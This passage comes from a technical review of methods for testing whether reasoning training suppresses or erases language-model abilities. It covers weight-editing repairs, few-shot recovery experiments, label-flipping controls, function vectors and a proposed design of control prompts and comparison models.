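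Reinforcement learning did more than undo the damage, since even the model trained on correct solutions gained about 17 points. The supervised training mattered too, because reinforcement learning without it reached only 35.0%. But its content hardly needed to be correct. Misra and colleagues got a final score of 69.3% using only eight very short examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Those examples can't have taught arithmetic, so they probably helped by showing the model how to lay out its reasoning and answer.

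Reinforcement learning with GRPO on olympiad problems was less reliable for the models damaged by other models' chat answers and didn't consistently restore their performance.

### Editing the weights

If the parent's weights are available, a tester can repair a model without any training. The simplest method is to mix the two sets of weights:

W = (1 − α) W_parent + α W_trained

Setting α = 1 gives the trained model, and α = 0 gives the parent. A value in between recovers some of the old skills but loses some of the new one.

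Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose a more selective edit. For each weight matrix, they use singular value decomposition to split the difference between the fine-tuned model and its parent into components of different strengths. They keep the strong components, which they believe carry the new skill, and discard the weak ones, which they consider a harmful by-product of training. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength.

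They tested this on two small models, each fine-tuned separately on seven tasks such as medical questions. This was task training rather than reasoning training, although one model, Qwen3.5-4B, reasoned before answering. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores on other tests by at least three points and raised 55 by at least that much. The edit recovered an average of 80.9% of each loss, compared with 76.3% for mixing the weights, a difference within the margin of error. The edit also kept 73.1% of the incidental gains, compared with 55.8% for mixing. Both methods kept about 97% of the accuracy on the fine-tuned task.

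These results are useful to someone who wants a model with both sets of skills. They are much weaker evidence of whether the fine-tuned weights still supported the lost ability, because both edits reintroduce the parent's weights. Setting α to 0 would restore every ability completely, even one that training had erased.

The same limitation applies to an edit that Jin and colleagues tested on the card game. They restored parts of a model's weights from an earlier checkpoint. In the Llama model, restoring the singular vectors (the directions of the weights' components) in the first 10 and last 5 layers brought back accuracy on the changed card values. Restoring only the components' strengths had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-7B changed little in the layer-by-layer test, so where the damage occurs may depend on the model.

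*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that corrects the model's final internal state. A gate turns the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the fine-tuned domain. A second network generates the repair for a new model by comparing that model's internal activity with its parent's on 150 general prompts.

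The repaired models reached 93.4% of their base models' average score on 15 general tests. The share of the loss that they recovered depends on how far fine-tuning had lowered that average. It would be about a third if the average had fallen to 90% of the base score, but 87% if it had fallen to 50%. The method also learns its corrections from general questions with known answers, so some of the recovered performance may have come from the side network instead of from abilities that the fine-tuned model still had.

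## What a recovery shows about what the model has learned

Suppose a parent model keeps to word limits in 70% of its answers and its reasoning-trained version does so in 40%. Four examples bring the trained model up to 65% and leave the parent at 70%. To conclude that reasoning training suppressed the ability without erasing it, a tester needs four premises:

1. The parent had the ability.
2. The loss is real and doesn't come from a fault in the test.
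3. The examples don't contain the ability.
4. The trained model now does the task in the same way as before.

If the examples didn't supply the ability, it must have come from the trained weights. If the model also produces its answers the same way its parent did, the recovered ability is the original one, not a substitute. No study appears to have checked all four premises for a reasoning-trained model and its parent. The evidence comes from experiments on prompting, on instruction tuning and on a model with deliberately limited training data, and much of it shows how a premise can fail.

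### What the parent could do, and what the model lost

A high score doesn't show exactly what a model can do. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 60 kinds of problem from economics and four sciences. In each, the model had to work out hidden quantities from data and then apply a textbook formula. For example, one problem gave the temperature of a cooling object at several times, and the model had to work out when it would reach 30°C.

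Without examples, GPT-5.2 solved 88.3% of the economics problems, but only 2.5% when the researchers replaced the economic terms with made-up names and kept the mathematics the same. In the four sciences, accuracy fell from 55–85% to 3–14%. GPT-5.2 could evidently recall a formula when the problem used familiar words, but could rarely find it from the numbers alone.

A model that stopped responding to those words after training would fail the same problems even if it still stored every formula. So the tester should define the ability narrowly, for example as obeying a word limit stated in plain English, and use the same wording for both models.

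Another of these problems shows that a model can appear to have lost an ability it still has, even when the prompt format and the scoring are sound. The problem gives the time that sediment takes to settle and asks for the new time after a shift in depth. GPT-5.2 chose the right law but subtracted the shift instead of adding it as the test expected, apparently because the question didn't make the direction clear. The model already knew the physics, and ten examples raised its accuracy on this problem from 26% to 100% by clarifying what the question meant.

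If reasoning training only changed which reading of an ambiguous question a model prefers, the tester would measure a loss and then a full recovery with few-shot examples, even though the model's ability had not changed. Rewriting the question to have only one reading would remove both the loss and the recovery.

### What examples can teach

Examples can also supply the missing ability themselves. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 worked solutions to the same kind of problem, it scored between 98.6% and 99.7% in every subject, including geoscience, where it had scored 55.3% without examples. The solutions spelled out the formula and every step, so the model only had to put in new numbers. With worked solutions to other problems from the same subject, it scored 66.9% in geoscience and 77.5% in economics, where it had scored higher without examples.

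Worked examples of the exact problem type could therefore produce a complete "recovery" in a model that never knew the formula. Answer-only examples carry less information, but a model can still learn from them. Ten such examples raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the economics problems with disguised terms from 2.5% to 40%.

In contrast, few-shot examples produced no measurable improvement in the *LittleLearner* model, which was trained only on elementary-school material. The paper compares it with a control model of the same design trained on unfiltered web pages. Even with 1,024 attempts at each grade 8 problem, the restricted model solved fewer than half as many as the control, so it probably had not learned most of the material taught after elementary school.

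They then put three solved problems in the prompt, written in different styles. These are the restricted model's scores in mathematics:

| Examples in the prompt | Elementary grades | Later grades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% |

If examples also helped other models only on material they had been trained on, a large gain from examples would be good evidence that a model already had the ability.

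But even solutions in full sentences raised the elementary score by only 2.8 points, so this model may learn little from any examples. The authors acknowledge that a model of this size may learn less from examples than the largest models do. They report no few-shot scores for the control model, which would have shown whether the same examples help a model that has learned the later material. GPT-5.2's results are a better guide to what a strong model can learn from examples.

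### When the examples contradict the model

Examples with random labels can show whether a model is relying on what it already knows, but this test doesn't work on models that adopt the wrong answers, as some do.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on labelling 100 film-review sentences as positive or negative. The prompt contained no instructions, only 32 labelled examples, and the researchers reversed some of those labels. They scored the answers against the true labels.

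| Examples with the wrong label | Accuracy | Average reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information about which label goes with which sentiment. R1 still scored 74%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have relied partly on what it had already learned about the words "positive" and "negative". The other 24 points of its original score depended on correct labels.

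When every label was wrong, R1 gave the true label only 6% of the time, far below chance. It presumably gave the opposite label for nearly all the other sentences, which it could do only by recognising their sentiment, so its ability was intact.

R1 behaved similarly with false information. When the prompt included a passage that placed Oslo on the Arctic Circle, R1 wrote in its reasoning that Oslo is much too far south, but still answered "Oslo" when asked where the circle crosses Norway, because that was the answer in the passage.

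These results make random labels a better control than fully reversed ones, because reversed labels mostly measure how readily a model follows its examples, while random labels give it no consistent rule to follow. Random labels can still mislead a model, so results with them may understate how much it had already learned. They also made R1 reason nearly four times as long, so the control needs a high token limit. In one case, with 75% of the labels wrong, R1 concluded that a sentence was positive if it contained an even number of e's.

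The study doesn't test R1's base model in the same way, so it can't show whether reasoning training made R1 more willing to follow wrong labels. Other models may hardly react to wrong examples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, for instance, solved logic problems equally well whether the solutions in its examples were correct or perturbed.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

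The case for suppression assumes that a model can have what it needs for a task and still fail until it sees examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* tests this with a map hidden from the model, such as a four-by-four grid with a different fruit at each of its 16 points. The model reads a random walk of 48 to 80 fruits, in which each step goes to a neighbouring point. It then reads six pairs that show a move of two points to the right, such as "lime" to "cucumber", and has to make the same move from another fruit.

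Each few-shot example is a solved problem of this kind, with its own walk and the fruits in different places, so the model can't copy the answer. The researchers gave three Qwen3 base models 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples and tested them on 300 questions for each of five maps. Accuracy was higher with examples than without them for every model and map. Examples based on maps of a different shape also helped.

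The researchers tested whether the models had worked out the map by training a probe, a simple mathematical readout of a model's internal activity, to predict which fruits were neighbours. The probe did about equally well however many examples the models were given, so the models had encoded the map even without examples, when they answered poorly.

The researchers then erased the map from the models' internal activity and, for comparison, erased an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map did more damage, relative to erasing the unrelated part, with 16 examples than with none. This was true for all 15 combinations of model and map, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The researchers conclude that the examples made the models use the map more.

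The absolute figures are less convincing. For the 4-billion-parameter model on the four-by-four grid, erasing the map lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.117 without examples and by 0.106 with 16. The relative effect grew because erasing the unrelated part lowered it by only 0.052 with examples, compared with 0.221 without them. On these numbers, the examples made the model less sensitive to random interference, but they didn't clearly make it depend more on the map.

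The examples also taught a shortcut. On the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the question use up 13 of the 16 fruits, and none of those can be the answer. A model that rules them out can pick from the remaining three and be right a third of the time without having learned the map, compared with one time in 16 when guessing among all the fruits.

The researchers ran two controls to measure how much this elimination contributed. In one, they shuffled the walk in the final question, which removed the information about neighbours but kept the list of fruits. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so most of their gain probably came from elimination. Three closed models, including GPT-6.1-Terra, did clearly worse.

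The other control counts only the responses that named one of the three remaining fruits. With examples, more than a third of these were correct, which is better than eliminating the other fruits and guessing among the three. The margin over one third was modest for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and large for the closed models. The authors conclude that elimination explains much, but not all, of the improvement.

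The experiment shows that a model can encode information it fails to use, and that examples can raise its score partly by teaching it a trick. It is not a direct test of recovery, because the map came from the prompt rather than from training and the models hadn't lost any ability.

### How examples signal a task

Research on function vectors examines more directly what a model takes from its examples. A function vector is an internal signal that encodes the task the examples show. Researchers find it by identifying the few attention heads that matter most for picking up the task and adding together their outputs at the last token of the prompt. They then test it by adding it to the model's internal state while the model reads a prompt without examples. For example, if the prompt contains only a country's name and the model responds with the capital, the vector has conveyed the task.

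This matters for recovery because the injected vector contains no example text for the model to copy. A vector extracted from examples about a few countries can hardly contain the capitals of all the others, so the model must already have known them. The inference is weaker for a simple new rule, because the vector could contain the rule itself.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, worked out how the examples in a prompt combine. They blocked the model's attention so that its last token could take information from only one example and the question, which gave a separate vector for each example. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of these:

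v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the vector from the i-th example and wᵢ is its weight. With 3, 5 or 10 examples, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the true vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 is a perfect match. Injecting the sum also reproduced most of the true vector's effect on the model's answers.

Examples that identify the task clearly influence the model more. In a past-tense task, "cut" to "cut" could mean either "use the past tense" or "copy the word", whereas "go" to "went" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues built prompts for such a task with ten examples, three of them unambiguous. Those three received 32% of the relevant heads' attention to the examples when the model processed each example in isolation, and 61% when the examples could influence one another, as they normally do.

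An example for a word-limit test can be ambiguous in the same way. If the example gives a 13-word answer to a request for at most 15 words, the model might learn to obey the limit or only to be brief. This is another reason to include at least one long answer. Wang and colleagues studied only simple tasks of this kind, mostly with small models, so their account may not extend to long reasoning.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the same idea to study lost abilities. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on a series of tasks and tracked how the function vectors changed. They conclude that models forget mainly because they activate the wrong function, rather than because training overwrites the old one, and that keeping the vectors stable during training reduces forgetting.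 Suppression would look like this inside a model, but the study used instruction tuning, mostly with LoRA, and reasoning training may affect models differently.

A tester with access to a reasoning-trained model's internal activity could extract a function vector while the model processes few-shot prompts, then inject it while the same model processes zero-shot prompts. If this restored the lost ability, the main role of the examples would have been to identify the task.

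### The same score by another route

A model can regain its old score without regaining its old way of working. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's answers with no examples and with ten answer-only examples, all of which followed the correct formula. A second model, GPT-4o, read each chain of thought and judged whether GPT-5.2 had derived its answer from a known law, fitted a pattern to the examples or mixed the two. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 96 of 100 cases. These are the results in percent:

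| Subject | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, ten examples | Derived from a law, no examples | Derived from a law, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 80.3 |
| Chemistry | 66.0 | 59.8 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| Physics | 85.0 | 85.2 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 74.7 |
| Geoscience | 55.3 | 68.7 | 85.7 | 65.7 |

The share of answers derived from a law fell in every subject, regardless of how accuracy changed. In biology, the share fell by 13 points while accuracy hardly changed. In geoscience, it fell by 20 points even though accuracy rose by 13, and the proportion of answers that reached the right number from the wrong law rose from 10% to 21%. With examples, three other models also did worse in economics and better in geoscience.

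In one economics problem, GPT-5.2 had to calculate the benefit to consumers when two firms compete. It correctly worked out that the firms would sell 66.7 units, both with and without examples. Without examples, it then applied the standard formula and got the correct answer, 1481.5. With examples, it instead interpolated linearly between the answers to two of them, one with sales of 60 units and the other with 70, and got 1544.8.

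The paper's title overstates the effect, because GPT-5.2 still derived at least about two thirds of its answers from a law in every subject. The change of method also explains only part of the change in accuracy. In economics, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.2% even among answers that GPT-4o still classed as derived from a law, and this accounts for about half of the overall loss. Jang and colleagues also acknowledge that a chain of thought may misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

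Even so, accuracy alone can't show that a recovered ability works as it did before. GPT-5.2's straight line was only 4% off because the question fell between two examples, and it could be much further off for sales of 200 units. A model that keeps to word limits by imitating the length of its examples would fail similarly on a request for 500 words.

If the model uses the same method as its parent, that doesn't prove suppression either, because it could have learned the method from worked examples. A match is stronger evidence when the examples contain only answers.

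### Control prompts and a comparison model

These failures suggest a series of control prompts, each removing one thing that the correct examples provide. The scores below are invented. Without examples, the trained model keeps to word limits in 40% of its answers, and its parent in 70%.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| No examples | 40% |
| Format only | 45% |
| Examples of another task | 48% |
| Right task, shuffled answers | 57% |
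| Right task, correct answers | 65% |

The format-only prompt uses placeholder text to show where the answer goes. The examples of another task should match the real examples in layout and length but involve no word limits, such as short factual questions with answers of various lengths. Together, these two prompts account for 8 of the 25 points gained. Those 8 points come from the layout, shorter reasoning or anything else that examples of any task would provide.

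For the shuffled prompt, the tester pairs each example request with the answer to a different request, so most answers break their word limits. This prompt adds 9 points, which is the best evidence of suppression. The examples showed the model that the task involved word limits, but wrong answers can't have taught it to obey them.

The last 8 points depend on the examples having correct answers. The model may have learned from those answers, or it may already have had the ability and scored lower with wrong answers because it treated them as correct, as R1 did with wrong labels.

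A comparison model that never had the ability can help decide between these. It should be as similar as possible to the trained model, as the two models in *LittleLearner* are to each other. For word limits, a tester could fine-tune the same base model on ordinary instructions without length requirements, then give it the same reasoning training. If correct answers raise this model's score by 3 points more than shuffled ones do, learning probably explains about 3 of the 8 points.

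This comparison assumes that both models learn equally well from examples. The tester can check this by using examples to teach both models an invented rule, such as ending every answer with a made-up word. Pretraining data also contains many requests for short texts, so any comparison model has probably learned something about word limits.

The last control is to test on types of problem that the examples don't cover. If all the examples have upper limits of 15 to 50 words, the test should include minimum lengths, limits of several hundred words and limits on the number of sentences. The model should improve on these too if it has recovered a general ability, but not if it has learned a narrow pattern from the examples.

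The table shows what a tester could conclude from different results, assuming the parent had the ability and the differences are larger than the noise.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The parent gains as much from the examples as the trained model | The examples help both models, so there is no evidence of suppression |
| Format-only prompts or examples of another task restore the score | The ability was probably intact, and the fault lay in the test or the style of response |
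| Examples with shuffled answers restore the score, but format-only prompts and other tasks don't | Suppression is likely |
| Only correct answers restore the score, and the comparison model gains as much | The examples can teach the task, so the training may have suppressed or erased the ability |
| Only correct answers restore the score, and the comparison model gains much less | Suppression is likely if both models learn equally well from examples |
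| The score returns only on problems like the examples | The model has copied or learned a narrow pattern |
| The score returns, but the model uses a different method | The weights support some way of doing the task, but the original ability may be gone |
| Examples fail, but brief retraining on unrelated data succeeds | The training suppressed the ability, and the examples failed to bring it out |
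| Examples and every other remedy fail | Erasure is possible but not established |

### Why a failed recovery doesn't show erasure

Examples can fail because fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability to use them. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned each of four models on three different series of tasks, and tested them on general tasks before and after, with no examples and with five. In all 12 comparisons, the average score worsened more with five examples than with none. The mean losses were 10.7 points with examples and 3.5 without.

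The clearest case is Llama-2-7B-chat on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. Before fine-tuning, it scored 57.9% with no examples and 59.0% with five. After fine-tuning on a series of classification tasks, it scored 47.4% with no examples but only 24.2% with five, about the level of guessing. A tester who looked only at the five-example score would have concluded that the ability was gone, but the score with no examples shows that the model could still do much of the task.

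The style of the examples can also lower a model's score without any damage from training. Answer-only examples cut the *LittleLearner* model's elementary mathematics score from 34.0% to 9.2% and its average response length from 352 characters to 41. The model could still do the arithmetic, but the examples led it to skip the working.

A low score can also be temporary. While Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a series of text-generation tasks, its score for counting objects fell to 67% of the original level, then rose to 122% after two more tasks. Those two tasks may have taught the model something about counting, but it is more likely that much of the ability was still there when the score was lowest.

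If the model relearned the ability no faster than one that never had it, the retraining comparison that Jain and colleagues used would suggest that training had erased the ability. That result would apply only to the retraining method and data tested.
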